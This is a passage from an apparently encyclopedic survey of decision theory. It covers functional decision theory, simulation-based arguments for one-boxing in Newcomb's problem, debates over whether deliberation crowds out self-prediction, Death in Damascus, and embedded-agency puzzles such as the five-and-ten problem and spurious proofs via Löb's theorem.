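Functional decision theory also faces a technical difficulty. A mathematical function could not have given a different output for the same input, so to suppose that it did is to suppose an impossibility, like 6288 + 1048 coming to 7000. Nobody has a fully satisfactory theory of what would follow. Kocurek, himself a causal theorist, offers a reply for the functional theorist in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. Most people don't know which function describes their decisions, so they can read "my procedure" as "whatever procedure I use", and they could have used one with a different output. This reply is not available to an agent that is certain which function it computes, as a program that can read its own source code might be.

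Most followers of functional decision theory have so far been outside university philosophy, as MacAskill notes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. However, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) defended the theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

### You may be the simulation

An agent can take one box for purely causal reasons. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, a blog post of November 2005, the computer scientist Aaronson starts by asking how the predictor could be so reliable. An agent can base her choice on anything she likes. Aaronson imagines a man who takes one box because the letters in three names he remembers from a summer camp add up to 27, an odd number. To predict that, the predictor would have to reproduce the man's memories and train of thought. Aaronson concludes that the predictor must be running a simulation so detailed that it amounts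 to a copy of the man. As far as the copy can tell, it is also standing in front of two boxes, so the man can't tell whether he is the copy.

If he is the copy, his choice comes before the predictor fills the box and causes it to be full or empty. With credence one half in each possibility, the causal advantage of taking one box is

0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500

Under the same causal formula, the agent still holds fixed everything his act cannot influence, but he no longer knows what that includes.

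Aaronson thought the idea might be new. Neal had reached it independently and explained it in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). He says in a footnote that he wrote a paper on it about twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected, and that a blogger under the name Count Iblis published the argument in December 2005. Neal seems to have had the argument first, though Aaronson seems to have been the first of the three to make it public. Aaronson returned to it in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), where he called it the only justification for one-boxing that made sense to him.

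The first term of the sum is worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 to the agent only if, supposing he is the simulation, he wants somebody else to have the money. The million goes to the actual chooser, while the simulated one gets nothing and the predictor presumably switches it off soon afterwards. Aaronson stated this assumption when a reader pressed him in the comments. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, by an anonymous mathematics student who found the argument independently, names the same assumption as the argument's possible point of failure. Neal argues that without it, a simulated chooser has nothing at stake, so the agent should decide as if he were certainly the actual one. He should then take one box on the evidential reading and two on the causal, as he would have if simulation had never been considered.

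The argument for taking one box holds even if the agent cares very little about the actual chooser or strongly doubts that he is the simulation. Suppose that, if he is simulated, he counts each dollar paid to the actual chooser as k dollars to himself. Taking one box is then better if 0.5 × k × 1,000,000 is more than 0.5 × 1,000, that is, if k is above 0.001. An agent who cares fully (k = 1) needs a credence of only about one in a thousand that he is the simulation.

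Neal thinks complete indifference would be bizarre and perhaps incoherent. He argues that the two choosers have almost identical thoughts, and that a person who cared only about "me", in a sense that excluded someone so similar, would have no reason to care about himself tomorrow either. This goes too far, because my future self develops from my present one, whereas the actual chooser does not develop from the simulated one, and somebody could care about the first relation and not the second. Neal's 2006 paper offers a better answer, which is that the agent may have meant to give the money to charity all along. Then both choosers want the charity to get a million dollars, and neither needs any sympathy for the other. The argument therefore works for an agent whose aims don't refer to himself, and for one with a little fellow feeling, but not for a strict egoist.

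It also requires the predictor's method to create someone the agent might be. In a comment on Aaronson's post, a reader called Wolfgang objected that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, which may involve only a small part of the brain. He added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could check whether a person had heard of it and accepted it. Aaronson replied that a person *could* let the choice depend on anything, but this does not fully answer the objection, since most people won't base their choice on a count of letters. Neal limits the argument to predictors that are almost never wrong, which he thinks would have to simulate thoughts. He adds that if such a simulation had no experiences, an agent who knew that he had experiences would know that he was the actual chooser. He also doubts that anyone could copy a human brain accurately enough, because quantum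 physics does not allow an exact copy without disturbing the original.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, explore how far the idea extends if an agent may treat a prediction as a simulation even when it isn't one. For example, the agent can model a predictor that is right 75% of the time as tossing a coin, filling the box at random on heads, and running a simulation on tails. His credence that he is simulated is then a quarter or a third, depending on a disputed question about how to count copies of oneself. Either way, causal reasoning favours taking one box, by about $249,000 or $333,000 respectively. Cooper and colleagues show that similar constructions work for many other problems, but not for all. They can fail where another party's behaviour jumps in response to a tiny change in how likely the agent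 is to choose something.

The resulting agent often acts as a functional decision theorist would, but for different reasons. When the functional theorist supposes that she takes one box, she supposes that the prediction changes along with her act. An agent who thinks he may be simulated supposes a change in only one of the two, and doesn't know which. This difference helps in Drescher's version of the problem, where the boxes are transparent. The simulated chooser also sees a million dollars, so an agent who sees it can't conclude that he is the actual chooser. He can therefore leave the $1,000 behind without acting for the sake of a million dollars he already has.

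### What would the other choice have paid?

Suppose someone took both boxes, found the opaque one empty and went home with $1,000, and is sure that nobody simulated her. A causal theorist would say that if she had taken only the opaque box she would have got nothing, because it was empty, while a functional theorist would say that she would very probably have got $1 million. More rounds of the game would not settle this, because the two theorists already agree about the contents of the boxes, the predictor's record and the average winnings of everyone who has played, and disagree only about the option she did not take.

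The disagreement also affects her regret, in the narrow sense decision theorists use. Her regret is zero on the causal reading, because she took the best option, but $990,000 − $11,000 = $979,000 on the functional reading. Even an observer who knew all the true chances would have to decide what to hold fixed before calculating how much her choice cost her.

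## Can an agent predict its own choice while still deciding?

When the traveller heard the traffic bulletin, her credence in a jam was 0.6 on the condition that she took the motorway. That number does not depend on how likely she is to take it. If she has taken the motorway on nine of the last ten mornings, a colleague could reasonably put the probability that she will take it again at 0.9. She knows her habits at least as well as he does, so it seems she could do the same. But several philosophers deny that she can rationally do so while she is still deciding. The American philosopher Isaac Levi, who defended this view for many years, summed it up in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

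### No certainty, or no credence at all

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that an agent who is choosing does not assign credence 0 or 1 to any of her options. The strong thesis is that she assigns them no credences at all, which rules out "I am 70% likely to take the motorway" as well as "I shall certainly take it".

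The weak thesis is easier to believe, because if the traveller is already certain that she will take the motorway, it is hard to see what she is still deciding. Rabinowicz lists seven supporters, including Richard Jeffrey and Levi. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi prefers a slightly different version, which requires only that each option be compatible with everything the agent fully believes. An event with probability 0 can meet this condition. For example, it is possible that the proportion of heads in an endless series of fair coin tosses never settles at one half, although the probability of this is 0.

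Levi also holds the strong thesis, and so does Wolfgang Spohn. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, laid it down as a principle that an adequate model of a decision must not contain the decision maker's probabilities for her own acts. Rabinowicz rejects the strong thesis. So does the decision theorist James Joyce, who thinks an agent must have beliefs about what she will decide if she is to see her acts as under her control. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects it too, and he gives a reason to doubt the weak thesis as well. A diner who is certain that she will order the red wine is still able to order the white. (She is like the man at the edge of the cliff, who could step off although there was no chance that he would.)

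Most supporters apply the strong thesis only to the choice the agent is making now. Levi allows the traveller to predict which road she will take next Tuesday, as long as she is not deciding about Tuesday now. Spohn is slightly stricter. When he says in summer that he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter, he means that he is unlikely to be in a situation where shorts would be the best thing to wear.

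Even with this restriction, the thesis has an odd consequence. Suppose that in the afternoon the diner gives credence 0.5 to ordering red wine that evening. Hájek points out that, if the thesis is right, she must lose this credence when she opens the wine list and starts to deliberate, although she has learned nothing relevant to it. He also describes someone torn between two job offers when one university raises its salary by $10,000. She seems to have become more likely to accept that offer, and it seems she can think so herself before she decides.

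### A bet on one's own act

The best-known argument for the strong thesis starts from the usual way of measuring credences. Someone who will pay up to 70 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains has a credence of 0.7 in rain. The price divided by the prize is her betting rate. Spohn noticed that this method fails when the bet is on something the bettor is about to do.

Suppose option A is worth 10 to her and option B is worth 8, and someone offers her a bet that costs 1 and pays 5 if she does B. If she accepts and does B, she gets 8 − 1 + 5 = 12. If she accepts and does A, she gets 9. Two other bets on B are included for comparison:

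| | Do A | Do B |
|---|---|---|
| No bet | 10 | 8 |
| Bet costs 1, pays 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Bet costs 16, pays 20 | −6 | 12 |
| Bet costs 0.1, pays 1.1 | 9.9 | 9 |

She should take the bet that costs 1 and then do B. Her acceptance doesn't show that her credence in B was at least 1/5, as it would if this were a bet on the weather, because she may have been certain that she would do A until she heard the offer. She should also take the bet that costs 16, which would suggest a credence of at least 0.8, but refuse the bet that costs 0.1, which would suggest a credence of at most 0.09. No single credence fits all three answers. Whatever the odds, she should take a bet only if its net gain exceeds 2, which is enough to make B better than A.

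Levi's version offers an agent a bet that she will do A, the better option. At any price below the prize, she profits by buying the bet and doing A, which she wanted to do anyway. Her fair price is therefore the whole prize, and her betting rate is 1. If her credence equals her betting rate, she is now certain that she will do A. By the weak thesis, B is then no longer an option for her, so she has nothing left to choose. Levi's complaint is that credences in one's own options are useless, not that they are incoherent. An agent who used them as she uses other credences would always find that her only remaining options were the ones she was going to choose.

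Hájek replies that credences are not betting rates. On most evenings, he is highly confident that he will fall asleep that night. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying, and his confidence would drop. The bet changes the credence it was meant to measure, but he had that credence before anyone offered the bet. Likewise, the woman may have thought she would probably do A before the bet on B gave her a reason to do something else.

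This seems to answer Spohn's betting argument, unless one defines a credence as a disposition to bet. Frank Ramsey, who laid the foundations of the subject in the 1920s, came close to defining it that way. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, show that his model has no place for credences in one's present acts, because a gamble on an act only adds to the act's payoff. But they also show that the model is easy to extend. The agent could carry a phone whose assistant predicts her choices from her restaurant bookings and past purchases, and we could count the phone's probabilities as hers whenever she has none. Whether the strong thesis is true of her then depends on whether the phone is part of her.

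Levi also has an argument that relies less on bets. He thinks a rational agent must be certain that she will choose rationally, so she considers only the best options possible. Hájek denies that she must be certain of this, and adds that the argument would fail even if she were. A traveller may be certain that she will take whichever road her model scores higher, but still have to calculate the scores to find out which road that is. Levi might reply that an ideally rational agent knows immediately which option is best, but such an agent would not need to deliberate.

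### "Will you?" and "do you expect to?"

Hájek finds the strong thesis puzzling for another reason. The traveller has all the evidence her colleague has and can also notice her own inclinations, so she should be better placed than he is to predict what she will do. Liu and Price (2019) reply in *Heart of DARCness* that she has a special way to find out what she will do, and that it takes the place of her colleague's way.

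Liu and Price compare predicting one's own choice to knowing one's own beliefs. Someone who wants to know whether her neighbour thinks it is raining looks for evidence about the neighbour, such as an umbrella. If she wants to know whether *she* thinks it is raining, she looks out of the window. She answers the question about her belief by answering the question about the weather, which philosophers call transparency. In the same way, she normally answers "What am I going to do?" by working out what to do. Liu and Price imagine the owner of a guest house who asks a guest whether he will have toast this morning, and also whether he *expects* to order it. The guest can answer the second question only by deciding about the toast. If the owner asked what he expected to order tomorrow, he could consult his record of past orders.

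They also answer the complaint that credences would vanish during deliberation. Before lunch, Miss Marple was 75% confident that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and now she is pacing the garden. It would be misleading to report her credence as 75%, but she has not yet formed a new one. Such gaps occur whenever revising an opinion takes time.

The Miss Marple example is of limited help, because she has new evidence and the diner with the wine list has none. Liu and Price accept this difference and rely on transparency to explain it. However, transparency supports only a weaker claim than the strong thesis. It explains why the traveller does not decide what to do by consulting statistics about herself, but it does not show that she has forgotten the statistics or that they no longer support the figure of 0.9. Liu and Price would call that figure a record of an earlier opinion,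 while Hájek would call it a credence she is not attending to. Liu and Price think that much of the dispute is about words.

They claim that Joyce, too, is closer to Levi than he thinks. Joyce allows the traveller a credence about her own decision, but he lets her ignore her past behaviour when she sets it. As the motorway comes to look better, she becomes more confident that she will choose it. Each rise in confidence is evidence for itself, because under the right conditions a belief about what one will decide makes itself true. Ramsey would have called this confidence a half-formed intention. Joyce also agrees with Levi that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should".

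### Difficult resolutions

*Deliberation and Prediction* (Vavova 2016), the reply to Hájek in the same journal volume, starts with choices harder than choosing a wine. In a case taken from the philosopher Berislav Marušić, a woman is thinking of running a marathon. She has kept about 30% of her past resolutions to exercise, so it seems she should expect to give up the training. But if she expects to give up, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run.

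Vavova compares this with a marathon that admits runners by lottery. The woman will certainly do the training, but she has only a 30% chance of a place. A bookmaker who takes bets on whether she runs should offer the same odds in both cases. But the woman should treat them differently, because she controls whether she keeps up the training, not whether she wins the lottery. If she treats her own perseverance as a lottery, she makes a mistake that may harm her, since she may give up because she expects to.

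Still, Vavova wants her to take her record into account. A smoker who knows how often people fail to quit can avoid quitting during a stressful month and find someone to support him. Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't make it impossible.

Running the marathon involves a choice today and a series of choices on cold mornings to come. Suppose finishing is worth 100 to the woman, giving up halfway is worth −50, and staying at home is worth 0. If she signs up with a 30% chance of finishing, her expected payoff is 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5, so she should stay at home. If a training partner raises that chance to 50%, the expected payoff rises to 25. The 30% is a forecast of what will follow if she signs up, not her credence that she will sign up, which she does not need for the calculation. The figures also illustrate Vavova's contrast, since a training partner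 can change her chance of persevering but cannot change the lottery.

Much of the literature is about people who expect to fail, like Professor Procrastinate, who predicts that he will not write a review he has strong reason to write. Hieronymi's April 2026 draft, *Prediction and Decision*, starts instead with "happy cases", in which a person predicts that she will do what she has strong reason to do. The traveller is such a case on an ordinary morning, when she expects to take the motorway because it is usually the better road. The expectation seems to do her no harm.

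### What a comparison needs

Spohn had a simpler argument for not assigning probabilities to acts. To compare two acts, an agent needs to know what each would lead to and how much she would like it. Jeffrey's formula uses Cr(O/X), her credence in each outcome O given the act X, but not Cr(X), her credence that she will do X. She can therefore simulate every option without any opinion about which one she will take.

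There is a catch in the term Cr(O/X), however. Textbooks usually define it as a ratio:

Cr(O/X) = Cr(O and X) / Cr(X)

If Cr(X) is 0, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. A traveller who is certain that she will not take the back road therefore has no figure for it to compare with the motorway's. On the strong thesis, Cr(X) does not exist, so the ratio is again undefined. So an agent who is certain what she will do needs another definition, as does one who follows Spohn and Levi.

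The usual remedy is to treat conditional credence as basic rather than define it as a ratio of unconditional credences. Ramsey thought it evident that someone can have a degree of belief in q given p without a definite degree of belief in p. Hájek prefers to take conditional credences as basic, although the ratio definition would have given him an argument against Spohn. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent's credences may have gaps, so long as one could fill them in consistently. This seems right in everyday cases. The traveller estimates 50 minutes for the back road from its length and usual traffic, which are the same however sure she is that she won't drive it. The causal formula avoids the division because it uses Cr(s), her credence in a state of the traffic.

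The remedy has a cost. While Cr(X) is above 0, the ratio ties Cr(O/X) to the agent's other credences. Once Cr(X) is 0, any value for Cr(O/X) is consistent with the laws of probability. If the traveller is certain that she will not take the back road, those laws no longer prevent her from supposing that it would take five hours. Only a sound model of the road does. (An agent that reasons by proving statements about its own program may lack even this protection, as the five-and-ten problem illustrates.)

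### Death in Damascus

For some decisions the causal formula does need a credence in the agent's own act. Gibbard and Harper use an old story in which a man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him that they have an appointment the next day. The man can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo. Death has already predicted where the man will be and written the name of that city in his diary. 90% of his predictions are correct, whichever city people choose. Survival is worth 1 and death 0.

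If q is the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo, his credence that Death will be in Aleppo is

0.9 × q + 0.1 × (1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

He survives if he and Death are in different cities. On the causal reading he holds the diary fixed, so

EU(Aleppo) = 1 − (0.1 + 0.8q) = 0.9 − 0.8q

EU(Damascus) = 0.1 + 0.8q

| Credence in going to Aleppo | Aleppo | Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
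| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The more he leans towards a city, the worse it looks. If he is sure that he will stay, he has an excellent reason to leave, and once he is sure that he will leave he has an equally good reason to stay. In Newcomb's problem the causal formula favours taking both boxes however the agent leans, but here the order of the options changes with q. (The evidential values are 0.1 for both cities, whatever q is.)

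The example is a problem for the strong thesis. Spohn saw that an agent without credences in her acts must also have no unconditional credences in anything that her acts are evidence for. If the man's credence that Death will be in Aleppo is 0.5, for instance, then 0.1 + 0.8q = 0.5, so q must be 0.5. If q is undefined, he can have no unconditional credence about where Death will be, and the causal formula gives no value for either city. Hájek uses the general point against Spohn. A supporter of the strong thesis can answer that the man should use only his credences conditional on each act, but that is the evidential calculation, which a causal theorist rejects.

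### Deliberation that settles down

In 1990, Brian Skyrms treated deliberation as a process that changes the agent's credences about which option it will choose. As Hájek describes it, the agent starts undecided, with some credence in each option. It calculates each option's expected value and the status quo, which is the average of those values weighted by its current credences. It then raises its credence in every option whose expected value is above the status quo, and calculates again.

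If the man in Damascus starts with q = 0.8, Aleppo is worth 0.26 and Damascus 0.74, and the weighted average is 0.356. Damascus is above the average, so he shifts some credence towards it, perhaps to q = 0.6. The values are now 0.42 and 0.58, and he shifts a little further. At q = 0.5 they are equal and he has no reason to move. This point is an equilibrium, and a stable one, because any drift towards one city makes the other look better. (He does have to go in small steps. If he jumped from 0.8 to 0, he would want to jump back.)

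Frank Arntzenius, who built on Skyrms's work, identified the decision itself with the credences the agent has at the end of rational deliberation. The man's decision is therefore a credence of 0.5 in going to each city, and the theory requires nothing more of him. Joyce stresses that the man gets evidence from his own deliberation. When he notices that he is leaning towards Aleppo, he learns something about where Death probably is, and he would be ignoring that evidence if he acted on the values at q = 0.8. Once he has taken account of all the evidence from his deliberation, the two cities are equally good and he may pick either.

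Skyrms also used the idea to connect decision theory with game theory, which studies choices that depend on one another. Decision theorists tell an agent to maximise expected payoff, whereas game theorists look for equilibria, which are combinations of choices that nobody has a reason to depart from. Skyrms showed that many of these equilibria are points where agents' deliberation settles. In a game of hide-and-seek with two equally good hiding places, the hider is equally likely to use each at equilibrium, and the man reaches the same answer for his two cities.

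This is a real use for credences in one's own options, which weakens Spohn's claim that they have none. Liu and Price can accept much of this point, since they distinguish the whole process from its individual steps. Between steps, the man may note how far he has come and treat this as a fact about himself, but within a step he asks only where he should go.

### Objections to the equilibrium

An equilibrium does not determine where the man should go, and he cannot stay at it. As soon as he sets out for Aleppo, his credence that he will go there approaches 1, and by his own formula going on is worth 0.1 and turning back 0.9. Joyce would have to answer that a man who turned back would soon have the same reason to set out again, so his choice can't be criticized for looking bad afterwards. This is fair, since every choice in this problem looks bad afterwards.

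The gap between the value of 0.5 and what actually happens is more troubling. At the equilibrium, the man's simulated payoff is 0.5 for either city, but only one in ten people who make such a choice survives. He knows this, and would put his own chance of survival at 10%. Arif Ahmed built an objection on this gap. Suppose the man can pay 0.05 for a coin whose fall Death cannot predict, and go where the coin sends him. He then survives half the time, so buying the coin is worth 0.45. On the causal reading he should refuse it, because whatever q is, at least one of the cities has a value of 0.5 or more. A causal theorist can say that Death is already in one city or the other and that the coin is only an expensive way to guess, but people who buy it survive five times as often as people who don't.

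The equilibrium can also make an agent too willing to accept small losses. If the journey to Aleppo lowers the man's payoff by 0.1, the causal value of Aleppo falls to 0.8 − 0.8q. The two cities are then equally good at q = 0.4375, so he may go to Aleppo. He would lose 0.1 on the journey and still have a 90% chance of meeting Death, the same chance as if he had stayed at home.

In other problems the equilibrium depends on where the agent starts. Suppose that a friend, instead of Death, has predicted the woman's destination with the same accuracy and gone there to meet her. A meeting is worth 1 to her in Aleppo and 2 in Damascus. The causal values are now 0.1 + 0.8q for Aleppo and 1.8 − 1.6q for Damascus, which are equal at about q = 0.71. If her credence that she will go to Aleppo starts below that, she ends up certain of Damascus, with a value of 1.8. If it starts above that, each step makes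 Aleppo look better, and she ends up certain of Aleppo, with a value of 0.9. So a woman who has usually gone to Aleppo, and who takes her starting credence from her record, will go there again and miss the better meeting. Joyce would let her ignore her record, but then she needs some other reason to start at one credence rather than another.

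## What goes wrong when an agent reasons about its own decision procedure?

An agent can run into trouble when its model includes the agent itself, along with its decision procedure. It may then be able to work out what it will do, and from that it can derive nonsense about the acts it won't do. The traveller avoids this problem because her model doesn't include her, so she can safely estimate the back road even when she is certain she won't take it. A chess program avoids it too, because it models the board and the rules but not itself.

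*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with a very easy choice. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets.

### The five-and-ten problem

The agent is a program, and so is its world. Let A be the agent's output, which is either 5 or 10, and let U be the money it receives. The world program has two lines:

If A = 10, then U = 10

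If A = 5, then U = 5

The agent has the text of both programs. (Programmers know a trick, called quining, by which a program can contain a full description of itself.) It spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the $5. If the search ends without one, it takes the $10.

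If the search is long enough, it succeeds and the agent takes the $5, even though this procedure looks like a cautious way to get the larger bill. This is unexpected because the $5 is not the better choice.

In standard logic, "p → q" ("if p, then q") is false only if p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false. On this reading, "If Paris is in Spain, the trains are free" is true because Paris is not in Spain.

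One also needs a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a system of logic can prove that a certain sentence is true if it is provable. Then, by Löb's theorem, the system can prove the sentence itself. With □P for "P is provable", the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P

A good system can prove "if P is provable, then P" only for sentences P that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because one might expect it to prove this for every sentence. The proof uses a trick like quining to construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P".

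1. Suppose L is provable. The system can check the proof, so it can also prove that L is provable. From these two it can derive P. So if L is provable, P is provable.
2. By assumption, the system can prove that if P is provable, then P.
3. Therefore, if L is provable, then P. But this is equivalent to L, so the system has now proved L.
4. Since L is provable, P follows from step 3.

Now let P be the sentence

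(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)

and assume that the agent's search is long enough to find a proof of P if there is one.

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent finds a proof of P, or of some other sentence with x greater than y, and takes the $5.
2. So A = 5, and by the world program U = 5. The first half of P is true.
3. Since "A = 10" is false, the second half of P is true too.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.
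5. The first four steps rely only on the text of the two programs, so the agent's logic can prove step 4.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

This reasoning is logically valid. The agent can also prove "A = 10 → U = 10" directly from the world program, and this does not contradict "A = 10 → U = 0". Together the two sentences imply only that the agent does not take the $10, which is true.

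### A score that ignores the world

Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious and the general phenomenon a spurious counterfactual. The agent treats "A = 10 → U = 0" as a statement of what it would get by taking the $10, although the sentence is true only because the agent does not take the $10.

The simulated payoff for taking the $10 should depend on what the agent would receive if it took the $10, but this zero doesn't. All seven steps would still be valid if the world program paid a million dollars for A = 10, because none of them uses the line about A = 10. McCarthy's greedy John avoids this error because his theory has a separate entry for A2, which he cannot change by proving that he will do A1.

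| | Take the $5 | Take the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Figure in the agent's proof | 5 | 0 |
| What the world program pays | 5 | 10 |

The agent expects $5 and gets $5, so its disappointment is zero, but its regret is $5. Demski and Garrabrant stress that further thought will not help, because the sentence the agent has proved is true. Experience will not help either, because the agent never takes the $10. A traveller who wrongly believes that the back road takes five hours is better off, because a map could correct her belief.

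People can draw equally absurd conclusions about the acts they reject. Someone who knows that she will take the $10 might reason that she would have to be blind to take the $5. This does no harm, because the $5 still looks worse and she takes the $10. But the program derives its absurd conclusion about the better option, and rejects that option as a result.

### Which proof comes first

The program treats the two acts differently, as Demski and Garrabrant admit. It takes the $5 if it finds a certain kind of proof and the $10 by default. A fairer program would look for any proof of what both acts yield, then take the act with the higher proven payoff. Its choice would depend on which proof it found first. If it tried short proofs before long ones, it would take the $10, because the correct payoffs can be proved from the world program in a line or two.

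Spurious proofs can also be short. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, the forum writer cousin_it (2012) considers a world that pays 5 for one act and 10 for anything else, and adds a long computation to the branch that pays 10. The correct proof has to work through this computation, but the spurious proof needs only the fact that the agent does not take that branch, so it stays about as long as before. An agent that tries short proofs first may then find the spurious one before the correct one. If the long computation returned 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the correct act, but only by luck.

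The agent also can't protect itself by checking its proofs. In cousin_it's main example, a separate program gives the agent a proof, which the agent verifies before acting. The program searches for a proof that the first act yields 5 and that anything else yields at most 5. Such a proof exists by Löb's theorem, and it is valid, so the agent accepts it and gives up the 10.

Garrabrant informally conjectured that proof length might help to separate the real consequences of an act from spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which one act pays 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not, while any other act pays 5. For an agent in this world, the paper derives two statements that meet the conjecture's condition, although intuitively the second is not a consequence of the first.

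### A little uncertainty

Many people first suggest that no real agent is ever certain what it will do. Even a program that has its own source code cannot be sure that its hardware will run it correctly. If the agent gives each act at least a small credence, it never has to divide by zero when it works out what would follow from an act.

However, an option's calculated value can be well defined and still be absurd. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left-hand path, which is worth 5 to it. The right-hand path is worth 10, but the agent believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and a damaged agent can expect to lose 100 in other ways. On the evidential reading, the value of going right is 10 − 100 = −90, so the agent goes left. The value is the same whether the agent thinks its chance of going right is one in a thousand or one in a million, because in both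 cases it believes it would go right only if damaged. If the agent goes left only because of this calculation, its reasoning has led it to choose the worse path.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a similar agent, which would pay a good deal to be reset if it found itself taking the best act. They conclude that an undefined figure is only part of the difficulty, since a defined one may reflect what could cause the agent to take the act rather than what the act would lead to. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can often reproduce the spurious proof within that 95%.

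### Trying the other bill now and then

If the agent sometimes actually takes the $10, it will learn what the bill is worth. To explore like this, it takes each act with a small probability ε, whatever payoffs it expects. The same policy could help the traveller who never drives the back road and so never learns that it takes 35 minutes.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows how an uncertain agent can still go wrong if it doesn't explore. The agent gets its credences from a logical inductor instead of searching for proofs. A logical inductor is a program that runs a market in which simple trading programs bet on mathematical statements. One trader starts with most of the money and uses it to make the $10 look worse than the $5. The agent follows the market and takes the $5, which voids the trader's bets about the $10 because they were conditional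 on the agent taking it. The trader's bets about the $5 were accurate, so it loses no money and can do the same in the next round.

A reader of Garrabrant's post suggested giving money to other traders so that the market would always assign each act some minimum probability. Another reader replied that this would not hurt the dishonest trader, which loses money only if the agent sometimes actually takes the $10. Exploration makes Garrabrant's agent do this, and the agent then learns to take the $10 in all but a small fraction of rounds.

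Exploration can be dangerous, and the man at the edge of the cliff should not step off it one time in a hundred to check his estimate. It can also mislead, because an act done at random may have different results from the same act done regularly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its program and wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it. A random theft might be profitable, because the interviewer cannot foresee it and may excuse it as a single lapse. But an agent that concluded that theft is profitable and made a habit of it would not get the job.

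Garrabrant has an example closer to Newcomb's problem. The agent takes either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it gets a much larger reward as well, say $100, if a predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor knows no more than the agent and cannot tell when the agent will explore. The prediction therefore stays the same when the agent departs from its habit at random, and taking the $10 always earns $5 more. The agent learns to take the $10 nearly every time and earns about $10 a round. If it had settled on the $5, it would have earned about $105. Garrabrant counts this as a failure. A causal theorist might say the agent has learned the right lesson about each separate choice, so how serious the objection is depends on what the agent should hold fixed when it compares its options.

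### Playing chicken with the universe

Exploration works only if the agent cannot predict when it will explore. Demski and Garrabrant suggest ensuring this with a rule that if the agent is too sure what it will do, it does something else. Agents that search for proofs can use a version of this rule, which researchers call playing chicken with the universe. Before the agent compares its options, it looks for a proof that it will not take some act. If it finds one, it takes that act immediately.

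It sounds reckless, but if the agent's logic proves only truths, the agent never has to carry out the threat. A proof that it won't take the $10 would lead it to take the $10, and the logic would have proved a falsehood. So there is no such proof. The rule also removes the spurious zero:

1. The world program gives a proof of "A = 10 → U = 10".
2. Suppose the agent's logic could also prove "A = 10 → U = 0".
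3. The two together imply that A is not 10, so the logic could prove that as well.
4. The agent would then take the $10, and the logic would have proved a falsehood.
5. So if the logic proves only truths, it cannot prove "A = 10 → U = 0".

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen studied this rule for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. His agents live in a predictable world, search for proofs in a simple order and know that order. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), playing chicken is the only way to guarantee that such agents act optimally. But a reader of Garrabrant's post points out that the rule is unnecessary if the agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop.

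The rule is less reliable when the agent's search for proofs is limited. Suppose an agent always pictures a number just before choosing it. It might prove that it will picture only a 5, and that it would picture a 10 if it took the $10. Together these imply that it will not take the $10. With an unlimited search, the agent would reach that conclusion and the rule would apply. If the search is limited, the agent might never reach it, but could still assume that it takes the $10, derive a contradiction, and use that to prove that taking the $10 has a payoff of zero.

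The rule that an agent must take any action it proves it won't take is harmless only if every proof is correct. An agent with a slightly wrong copy of its own program could "prove" that it won't step off a cliff, and then step off because it follows the rule.

### Changing one item in a diagram

Soares and Fallenstein look for a definition of the best act, and would accept one that no computer could run. They consider two ways to formalize updateless decision theory. This theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, recommends the policy that would have seemed best before the agent observed anything.

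The first way uses a diagram like Pearl's, except that the agent intervenes on a node that represents its decision procedure. This avoids the spurious zero, because the agent never uses the fact that it will actually do something else. It also avoids the problem with cosmic rays if the agent cuts the arrow from the damage to the choice.

But somebody has to draw the diagram, and an exact description of a computer is about transistors, none of which is "the decision". A diagram that leaves out the transistors may still miss a consequence of choosing one act over another, such as the machine overheating from heavy calculation. The diagram must also show everything else that depends on the same procedure. Another machine might run it in a different programming language, or copy the agent's choice 80% of the time and do the opposite otherwise. Soares and Fallenstein know of no general method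 for finding all such connections.

### Starting from the best outcome

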